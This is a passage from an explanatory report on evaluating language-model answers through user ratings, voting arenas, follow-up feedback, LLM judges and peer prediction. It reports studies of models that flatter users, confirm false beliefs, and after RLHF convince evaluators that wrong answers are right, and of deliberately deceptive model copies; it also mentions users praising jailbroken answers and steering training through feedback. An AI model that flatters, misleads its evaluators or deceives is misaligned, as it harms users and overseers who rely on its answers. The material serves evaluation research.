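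Anthropic cautions that people who rate conversations with its Claude models may differ from other users, and that they probably rate very good and very bad conversations most often. The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. As a model makes fewer basic mistakes, complaints about them disappear, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the rated sample even if they have not become more common.

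### Voting arenas

Asking people to choose between two answers avoids part of this problem, because voters don't need a fixed standard for what deserves a thumbs up. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, lets anyone enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, to convert the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the time.

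Arenas have the advantage of new questions from real people, but the voters choose what to ask and often can't check the answers. According to *compar:IA* (2026), which describes an arena run by the French government, some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested this with 137,293 votes from the French arena. They reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting, then measured features such as bold text, lists, length and variety of vocabulary. They used a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for these features to estimate how each was related to winning, after allowing for which model wrote the answer.

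Answers with one standard deviation more bold text than their opponent had 11% higher odds of winning, and those with one standard deviation more vocabulary variety had 17% higher odds. If the two answers were otherwise equal, these advantages would raise the share of votes won from 50% to 52.6% and 53.9%, respectively. Length had a smaller effect, of about 8%, but longer answers also contain more bold text and lists, so the effects are hard to separate. The first answer won 49.94% of the time, so the voters, unlike many LLM judges, showed no overall preference for either position.

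Small effects on single votes can still move a model many places in a crowded ranking. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. By default, the arena's public leaderboard applies a simpler adjustment for length and formatting. In July 2026 that adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

Adjusting the rankings did not bring them closer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Zilinskas and colleagues found that, across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for every feature. The formatting adjustment did not change the correlation by more than chance could explain on any of seven capability measures. Few people would expect GPT-5.3 to rank 47th, as it did in the raw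 ranking, but neither it nor Mistral Medium was among the 38 models, so this comparison can't settle whether their large moves were justified.

Like the length correction for LLM judges, the adjustment may remove credit that good models earned, in this case for organizing their answers better. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same content with and without the formatting. In the existing votes, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning among people who voted after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds among those who had continued the conversation. The effect of vocabulary was about the same in both groups. People may pay less attention to formatting once they have worked with an answer, but those who continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

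Individual votes are also very noisy. Even with both models' identities and every measured feature as inputs, the statistical model correctly predicted the winner in only 64% of the votes it had been fitted to. Arenas compensate by collecting thousands of votes per model, but a company can also exploit the noise.

### Choosing the best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Part of the benefit is legitimate, since a company that tests several versions may find one that people prefer. But luck also affects each score, so choosing the highest one partly selects for luck.

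The researchers measured this by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, in the arena without telling its operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The margin of error was about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is quite normal. If that margin is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 21 points too high on average, because the highest of 27 random draws typically lies two standard errors above the mean. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though that gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

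Private testing also gives a company more of the arena's questions to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added arena data brought little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome. However, any company that could enter the same model twice could check their result with identical copies by repeating the test.

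### What people do next

Users react to answers within a conversation far more often than they rate them, and they do so without being asked. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the site that runs Chatbot Arena, and WildChat comes from users who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. More than half of the messages later in the conversations contained feedback on the previous answer, nearly all of it negative. This figure overstates the rate for LMSYS, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier set selected for containing feedback.

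The labels follow a scheme by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who divide negative feedback into rephrasing, pointing out an error, correcting it and asking for clarification. People can apply this scheme fairly consistently, as two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.70 when judging whether a message contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini did much worse on whole conversations. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback. Newer models would probably do better, but developers who collect such signals automatically need to know these error rates.

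Praise is rarer than criticism and riskier to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that the questions that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and lower in quality in LMSYS. Many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised it when it complied with their requests. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some of the answers that a safety team most wants to prevent.

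Edits are more specific than praise or complaints because they show which words the user replaced. Ge Gao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn users' edits into written descriptions of their preferences, then added these to later prompts. But users may not have read the text they leave unchanged. If someone changes "Hey" to "Dear" in a draft email and sends it with the wrong date, the edit shows a preference for formality but doesn't reveal the error.

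Accepted code needs the same caution. A programmer may accept `DELETE FROM accounts;` in an editor because it looks like what they asked for. The model's developer logs the acceptance before the programmer has run the code. Recording whether the code passed its tests and was still there a week later would be more informative, though programmers also delete good code when their plans change.

A single follow-up is hard to interpret because "Make it shorter" could express a lasting preference or the needs of one particular email. To try to separate the two, Wang and colleagues take the model's internal activity during an answer after feedback, subtract its activity during the first answer, and average the differences over many conversations. Changes specific to one topic should mostly cancel out, while a recurring preference should remain. Adding the average to the model's activity on a new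 question then pushes the answer towards that preference.

In tests with Qwen3-8B, the best version of this method scored 241 points higher than the unmodified model on an arena-style rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. However, language models played all 40 users, and another language model judged the answers for them. Real users may be less consistent.

### The dispute over learning from complaints

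If a complaint contains information that the model lacked, training on it should help. Liu and colleagues tested this with answers that users had criticized. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each question, one after reading the old answer and the complaint, and one from the question alone. The researchers trained small models to imitate one set or the other. GPT-4 scored these models on MT-Bench, whose questions are fairly short, and on a sample of 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench.

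| Source of the complaints and model trained | MT-Bench, question alone | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, question alone | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna 7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral 7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna 7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral 7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may then follow the stated instructions less closely.

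Another of their results suggests that the evaluator may be part of the problem. A reward model compared the two sets of new answers. Given only the original question, it rated the answer written with the complaint higher 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, that rose to 48%. An answer that meets a user's later request can score worse when the evaluator isn't given that request.

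Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that this is the main reason feedback has looked unhelpful. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of error in them, producing 2,000 flawed answers. One kind of error was leaving out a crucial detail. Their example is a command for deleting inactive users that loses its `WHERE` condition, the same flaw as in `DELETE FROM accounts;`. Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each error, in the style of a user typing quickly.

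For a more realistic test, they took 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They left out complaints that reflected only one person's needs, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe from someone who hadn't mentioned being vegan. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised every answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint.

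In a separate step, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, as an ordinary LLM judge would. The most important cases are those where only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem.

| | Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | Planted errors, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without the complaint | 70% | 26% | 86% | 49% |
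| Problem fixed with the complaint | 89% | 53% | 96% | 81% |
| Judge preferred the revision with the complaint, all pairs | 32.5% | 35% | 27% | 51% |
| The same, decisive cases only | 34% | 54% | 55% | 81% |

The complaints helped the models fix the planted errors. Even a complaint that said only "wrong" raised the share of fixed answers by about 3 to 10 percentage points. But when the complaints were real, the judge chose the corrected answer in only 34% of decisive cases for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's.

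The judge could recognize the planted errors in an easier comparison. When it compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Two full revisions differ in many other ways, and those written without a complaint contained more changes to style, which may have influenced its choices.

The judge also did worse on problems that are hard for models. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's decisive cases with planted errors, it chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but 72% of the time when it had needed the complaint to do so. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges grade poorly on questions they can't answer.

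The evidence from real conversations is much weaker than the evidence from planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check a sample of Gemini's decisions about whether a problem had been fixed. The kappa for agreement between the people and Gemini was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Kappa tends to be low when most items fall into one category, and only 63 real examples counted, so Gemini may be somewhat better at this task than 0.24 suggests. But the 89% and 70% figures, and the choice of which cases were decisive, depend on Gemini's decisions. Nobody checked the judge's preferences by hand, because the annotators found long technical answers too hard to compare.

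The table gives another reason for doubt. Restricting the comparison to decisive cases should make the judge's task easier. With planted errors, it doubled the rate at which the judge chose Gemini's corrected revision, from 27% to 55%, but with real complaints the rate rose only from 32.5% to 34%. Either the judge can barely detect real fixes, as the researchers believe, or many of the cases counted as decisive were not. Finding out which is true would require a more reliable check of the fixes.

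The two studies also measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a user's complaint about an answer helps a model revise that answer, but they did not train any models. Liu and colleagues tested whether training a model on such revisions improves its answers to new questions from other people. GPT-4's preferences may have hidden some of the benefit, but a model could also learn from one user's complaint to answer in a way that doesn't suit the next user.

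### Learning from a follow-up message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use follow-up messages without writing new answers. Their method relies on the fact that a model often understands its mistake once it has read the user's reply. It compares the probability that the model gives to each token of its original answer with and without that reply in the prompt:

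A = ln p(token | question, earlier tokens, reply) − ln p(token | question, earlier tokens)

Training lowers a token's probability if the user's reply makes the token less likely (A is negative) and raises it if the reply makes the token more likely (A is positive). In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for YES or NO only. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the comma from 0.5 to 0.05 and raises that of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88. Then A is ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.30 for the comma and ln(0.88/0.80) = +0.10 for "YES", so the model learns to keep its answer but stop after the first word.

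Similarly, if the user replies that the delete command removed every account, a model that is good at SQL should then give a much lower probability to the semicolon after `accounts`, where a condition should have followed. The probabilities of the earlier words could stay about the same. An ordinary thumbs down would count against the whole answer, including the parts that were right.

A user's reply on another subject should have little effect. When the answer was a draft email and the user next asked for 27 × 4, the values were close to zero throughout. The researchers could therefore train on conversations without first having someone label the feedback.

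The researchers used about 14,000 WildChat conversations, most of which another group had selected because they contained signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five tests, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval. Its gain on IFEval, from 83.9% to 85.0%, is small but useful evidence in the dispute over complaints, because a program checks those answers and an LLM judge's preferences can't affect the result. With conversations picked at random, the model still improved a little on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but its score on difficult coding and mathematics questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8 points on AlpacaEval and lost about 1 point on the difficult questions.

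The method cannot check whether the user is right. If the lamp shop's customer wrongly insists that the limit is 14 days, the model will probably give "30" a lower probability and learn from that. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could deliberately train a model towards unsafe behavior by encouraging it over many conversations. Training depends on how the model interprets the user's reply, so a reply that praises a harmful answer would make the harmful parts more likely.

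### Does approval track benefit?

Users can also sincerely approve of answers that harm them. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggested this but didn't isolate the effect of user ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for direct evidence in people's conversations with Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a person with less control over their own life, which they call disempowering. A model might confirm a false belief, such as a user's suspicion that their colleagues are spying on them. It might decide moral questions for the user, such as whether their partner is a bad person. Or it might take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message the user sends to a romantic partner. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation's potential for each of the three, from none to severe.

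In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for moral judgments and one in 6,000 for personal decisions. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships. Users mostly asked for these answers, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and rarely objected to them.

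Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a sample separate from the week's, made up of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate in conversations with moderate or severe potential to the rate in all rated conversations. They made the same comparison for conversations with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written.

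| What the model may have distorted | Thumbs up where there was potential for harm | Thumbs up where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Personal decisions | Above average | Well below average |

Users rated all kinds of potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than other conversations. Ratings fell when users seemed to have acted on the advice, but only in conversations about moral judgments or personal decisions. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favorably, even when they had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs.

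This pattern is partly due to how the researchers identified harm. They often marked a moral judgment or personal decision as harmful because the user expressed regret, and someone who writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to leave a thumbs up. They usually marked a false belief as harmful because the person acted on it, which requires no regret. The ratings therefore fell where users had noticed a problem. Unnoticed harm would not lower them, just as the 400 unnoticed errors in the earlier example did not.

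The comparison doesn't prove that the risky answers caused the higher ratings. People discussing their relationships with Claude may give a thumbs up more readily than people fixing a program, although the pattern was similar across subjects. A rating also covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply.

Users' preference for disempowering answers doesn't necessarily carry over to a reward model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best answer to each. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. The reward model had been trained to favor helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which may have offset users' preference, but using it to choose answers didn't reduce disempowerment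 either.

### Flattering and persuasive answers

Experiments can separate users' approval from their benefit more clearly, because researchers decide who gets which answer. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested advice about personal conflicts. People who talked to a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced they were right. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who chose a model by these ratings would have picked the flattering one, even though it left people less willing to make up.

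Flattery can also affect how factual answers are judged. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken belief over one that corrected it.

Answers can mislead people without flattering them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. After training on rewards based on human approval, the models convinced people more often without getting more answers right. The share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Some of the wrong programs were harder to read or passed the simple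 tests that people tried.

These participants were checking the answers on purpose. Ordinary users who want to get on with their work will probably check less, and may never learn that a program fails on cases they didn't try. Asking users for a second rating after they have run the code or returned the lamp would catch some of these errors, but only the ones that have caused noticeable problems by then.

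## How can an evaluator be checked without an answer key?

Developers usually make a small answer key. They pick perhaps 100 answers at random, have experts mark each one right or wrong, and compare the marks with the evaluator's verdicts. The comparison shows what share of the right answers the evaluator accepts and what share of the wrong ones it accepts (its false-positive rate). Developers can then use these two rates to correct for the evaluator's errors across thousands of answers that no expert has read.

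### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. In the experts' sample, it accepted 95% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. If every answer were bad, the judge would still pass 40%, and if every answer were good, it would pass 95%. The observed 80% lies 40 points into that range of 55, so

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (share of good answers accepted − false-positive rate) = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.73.

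Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Dividing by 0.55 also magnifies errors, so a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a 1.8-point error in the corrected rate. With a false-positive rate of 70%, the same error becomes four points, and with 85% it becomes ten. If the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, the formula divides by zero.

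The two acceptance rates are uncertain too. Only about 27 of the 100 labelled answers will be bad, so the false-positive rate has a standard error of about nine points. With this uncertainty included, the corrected rate of 73% has a standard error of 5.8 points. If the developer ignored the judge and used the share of the 100 answers that the experts marked right, the standard error would be 4.5 points. The correction therefore makes the estimate worse here, and it helps only when the developer knows the judge's error rates much more precisely.

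Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It has three steps:

1. Take the judge's pass rate on all 10,000 answers, which is 80%.
2. On the 100 labelled answers, subtract the judge's pass rate from the experts'. If the experts accept 74 and the judge accepts 82, the difference is −8 points.
3. Add the difference to the first figure, which gives 72%.

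The judge's 10,000 verdicts give a precise but biased figure, and the labelled sample measures the bias. If the sample contains unusually many good answers, both the experts and the judge will accept more answers, which cancels out much of the sampling error when their acceptance rates are compared. A later version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the judge gets and uses only the experts' labels if the judge is useless. The table compares the methods for the judge in this example.

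| Method, with 100 expert labels and 10,000 judge verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Experts' labels only | 4.5 points |
| Corrected pass rate | 5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.8 points |
| PPI++ | 3.5 points |
| Corrected pass rate, if the judge's error rates were known exactly | 0.7 points |

With PPI++, 100 expert labels combined with 10,000 judge verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 160 expert labels alone. This gain is useful but modest for so many verdicts. The last row shows that it is limited by how little the developer knows about the judge's errors.

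*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce that uncertainty by considering only plausible error rates for the judge. Within those limits, its method looks for the true rate and the two judge rates that together best explain all the data. The limits come from the experts' labels, so the method still needs a labelled sample. For example, if the judge accepted 11 of 27 bad answers, the method would allow a false-positive rate of roughly 31% to 52%.

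In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for high- and low-confidence verdicts lowered it by up to about 30%. Because squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to adding about 10 and 43 labels per 100. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, if the limits exclude the judge's real error rates, they bias the estimate, and collecting more judge verdicts won't remove that bias.

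All of these methods assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated, which isn't true when users choose which answers to rate. Error rates measured on one version of a model may also not hold for the next, particularly if the developer trained that version on the judge's verdicts.

### When experts disagree or get it wrong

Experts often have to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" when they could defend either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge.

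Suppose 70 of 100 answers are clear cases and 30 are borderline, and experts who must label every answer acceptable or unacceptable call all the borderline ones acceptable. Judge A gets every clear case right but calls the borderline ones unacceptable, so it agrees with the experts on 70 answers. Judge B gets ten clear cases wrong but calls the borderline ones acceptable, so it agrees on 90. A developer who picks the judge with the higher agreement will choose judge B, even though only judge B made real mistakes.

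In the researchers' alternative to forced choices, raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable, and the developer compares these sets of verdicts with the judge's. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual comparison with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen this way. A clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option also helps. For existing data, the researchers suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small subset. In their tests, about 100 items worked almost as well as having both kinds for everything.

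The 31% depends partly on assumptions, because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers had to simulate which other verdicts those people would have found reasonable, using a range of values based on how the models behaved. If people rarely see more than one reasonable verdict, the usual comparison does less harm.

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that several of a model's answers to physics problems were marked wrong at first but turned out to be right. The model had found errors in the human solutions. Such errors will matter more as models improve, because they will account for a larger share of the model's apparent mistakes.

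Errors in an answer key can even give the worse of two judges the higher score. Suppose a key has four wrong entries in 100. A judge that makes no errors will score 96%, while a judge that makes two errors, both of which are also in the key, will score 98%. If experts recheck only the cases where each judge disagrees with the key, both judges will score 100%, because the second judge's errors match the key and are never rechecked. Experts therefore also need to recheck some of the cases where judge and key agree.

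### Planted errors and identical answers

A developer can sometimes create test cases with a known right verdict without asking an expert. They can damage a good answer, for example by deleting the `WHERE` condition from a database command, and check that the judge prefers the original. They can also show the judge two copies of the same answer, which it should always call a tie.

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test. Dark current is the weak signal that a camera sensor produces in complete darkness. For each of 102 questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, they gave each judge two identical answers, then a good answer and a worse one, according to the benchmark's labels. They tested each judge with a neutral prompt and a stricter one.

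| Judge | Prompt | Preferred one of two identical answers | Chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 91% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | Strict | 0 of 102 | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% |
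| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 87% |

With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 scored perfectly on the identical-answer test but chose the better answer in only 59% of 204 comparisons. The prompt reduced its wrong choices from 35 to 16 but increased its ties from 1 to 67. A judge that called every pair a tie would also pass the identical-answer test, so passing means little unless the judge can also tell good answers from bad.

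The researchers had decided in advance to count a judge as useful only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its success rate was at least 75%. Both older Qwen models missed this threshold with the strict prompt, Qwen3.6 by only half a percentage point. The neutral gpt-oss judge chose well but twice preferred one of two identical answers, so its true rate of such preferences could be above the 5% limit.

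A judge can show no preference between identical answers in 102 tries and still be biased. If it preferred one of the two answers 2.9% of the time, it would have a 5% chance of showing no preference in all 102 tries, since 0.971¹⁰² ≈ 0.05. A developer would need about 500 pairs with no preference to lower the rate that has the same 5% chance of going undetected to 0.6%.

Usami and colleagues ran such a test with 485 further questions and a Qwen3.5 judge. The judge never preferred one of two identical answers, and with the strict prompt it matched the benchmark's labels on 80% of the other comparisons. But on questions that required following precise instructions, it matched them on only 58 of 154, or 38%. A developer who planned to use the judge for such questions and relied on the overall figure would have greatly overestimated its agreement with the labels.

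An average can also make a judge look worse than it is. In an earlier test, Llama 3.1 8B preferred one of two identical answers in 80 of 120 cases. All 80 were pairs of empty or blank answers, and it called a tie on all 40 pairs that contained text. A developer could fix this by rejecting blank answers before they reach the judge.

To test judges on planted errors, the researchers made 96 tasks, each with a correct program, an equally correct program written differently, and a faulty one. The programs were small, so the researchers could check their behaviour completely by running them on every input the task allowed. Three newer judges always called the two correct programs a tie. Qwen3.8 Flash preferred the correct program to the faulty one about 96% of the time with the neutral prompt, and gpt-oss-120b always did.

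These results show that the judges could recognise faults in simple programs, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The test also doesn't help with errors that a judge can't detect without a document, such as a changed refund period.

### Repeating the question

A developer can check without labels whether a judge's verdicts change between runs, depend on the order of the answers or contradict one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called SAGE that is built entirely from such checks. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and the test counts how often its verdict depends on the order and how many verdicts would have to change to give a consistent ranking. When all six answers came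 from the same model, and so were close in quality, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of pairs.

More consistent judges also tended to be more accurate. Across 13 models, the rank correlation between consistency under swapping and the score on RewardBench 2 was 0.89. A developer could therefore use the test to narrow down a long list of judges before paying for labels. Stronger models are probably both more consistent and more accurate, which would explain the correlation. But the correlation may not hold if developers start choosing or training judges for consistency, because consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy.

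Human raters in the same study were inconsistent too, on about a third of the harder pairs. Some inconsistency is reasonable, because a rater may choose either of two nearly equal answers. But it also means that the experts' labels in the first part of this section contain noise.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) applied several of these checks to judges for a model that coaches dental hygiene students. They first looked for missing or impossible scores, then compared judges that run on local hardware with commercial ones, and finally tested whether any judge favoured its own model family. On six of seven criteria, two of the three local judges agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other.

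The checks found problems, such as answers that broke off early and cases where only one judge flagged a hallucination. They did not establish which of two coaching models was better, although one led in 29 of 35 comparisons. They also did not show that any judge was right about dental hygiene, because no expert in the field has graded the answers yet.

### Changes that should and should not matter

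A judge that never changes its verdict is perfectly consistent, so it makes sense to test whether a judge responds to changes in the quality of an answer, as well as whether it ignores changes that don't matter. Both tests bear on what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this by having judges decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims. Some edits, such as a change of format, should not affect the verdict. Others broadened the claim, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", or made it more definite, such as by removing "may". Three people checked all 478 edited pairs without knowing what each edit was for, and the researchers kept the pairs where the majority's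 judgment matched the intended effect.

Seven judges then graded the claims on a scale. For each judge, the researchers set the cut-off for a changed verdict so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. The table shows the average results.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different format | No | 3% |
| Different tone | No | 5% |
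| Different order of clauses | No | 8% |
| A stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes | 45% |
| Extension to another field | Yes | 45% |
| A wider population | Yes | 30% |
| A condition left out | Yes | 38% |
| An intensifier added | Yes | 24% |
| A hedge removed | Yes | 21% |

Overall, the seven judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the edits that mattered, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. Every judge was better at detecting when a claim had been broadened than when it had been made more definite. This is worrying for factual answers because models often overstate a claim by turning "this may help" into "this helps".

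The figures depend on the cut-off. A lower one would catch more of the important changes but also react to more harmless ones. The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, and the test covers a single kind of error, so leading models could do considerably better. Whatever the figures, a good result on one half of the test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict ignores every harmless edit but also misses every important one, and a judge that always changes its verdict does the reverse.

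Chen and colleagues also asked how much a judge's agreement with existing labels proves. They trained simple programs to predict which of two answers a benchmark preferred, using only surface features such as length and punctuation. The programs were right 62% of the time on RewardBench and 67% on the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. The agreement of about 80% that made LLM judges popular looks less impressive when a program that can't understand the answers can achieve much of it.

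The votes may still be right, but a judge could score well partly by relying on the same features. RM-Bench, which gives each answer in several styles so that the winner can't be identified by style, was the hardest to predict, at 55%.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

A judge that accepted the lamp shop's "30 days" every time, in any order and in any format, would pass all the checks so far. Peer prediction is meant to get closer to the truth by comparing answers from different models. Economists developed it for surveys and crowdsourcing, where nobody can check what people report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

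Several models answer the same question. Another language model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model, the source, earns

score = ln p(other answer | source's answer) − ln p(other answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, it scores ln 4 = 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, it scores −0.69. Every model serves as the source for every other model, and the expert never has to decide which model is right.

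A small example shows why honest answers can score higher. Two models answer yes-or-no questions, each saying "yes" half the time, and their honest answers agree 80% of the time. Using these rates, the expert gives one model's answer a probability of 0.5 before seeing the answer from the other model, the source. It then changes that probability to 0.8 if the source gave the same answer and 0.2 if it didn't. The source's score rises by ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 when the two agree and falls by 0.92 when they don't.

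| What happens | Source's average score |
|---|---|
| Both models answer honestly | 0.19 |
| The source answers at random | −0.22 |
| The source alone reverses its answers | −0.64 |
| Both models reverse their answers | 0.19 |

If the other model is honest, the source does best by being honest too. Qiu and colleagues prove this in general, assuming all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how likely different answers are and how they correlate. They also prove that no other stable arrangement scores higher than everyone being honest. But another arrangement can score just as high, as the last row shows, because two models that both reverse every answer are as predictable as two honest ones.

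Real models have learned from different data and don't share all their beliefs. A second proof covers this case if there are enough models and experts, they come from the same population, and their beliefs don't differ too much. For questions with four options, a moderate spread of beliefs (2 on the paper's combined measure) and at most 0.1 to gain from lying, the formula requires about 1,500 models and 1,500 experts. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover experiments with four models and one expert.

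In those experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert, SmolLM, has only 135 million parameters, but it worked better than a 7-billion-parameter judge that scored the answers directly.

Peer prediction was also good at telling honest models from copies instructed to deceive. Ordinary LLM judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was five to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. With an expert of 360 million parameters, an honest Qwen2.5 7B outscored its deceptive copy on 78.5% of questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert does well because it can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the source's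 answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

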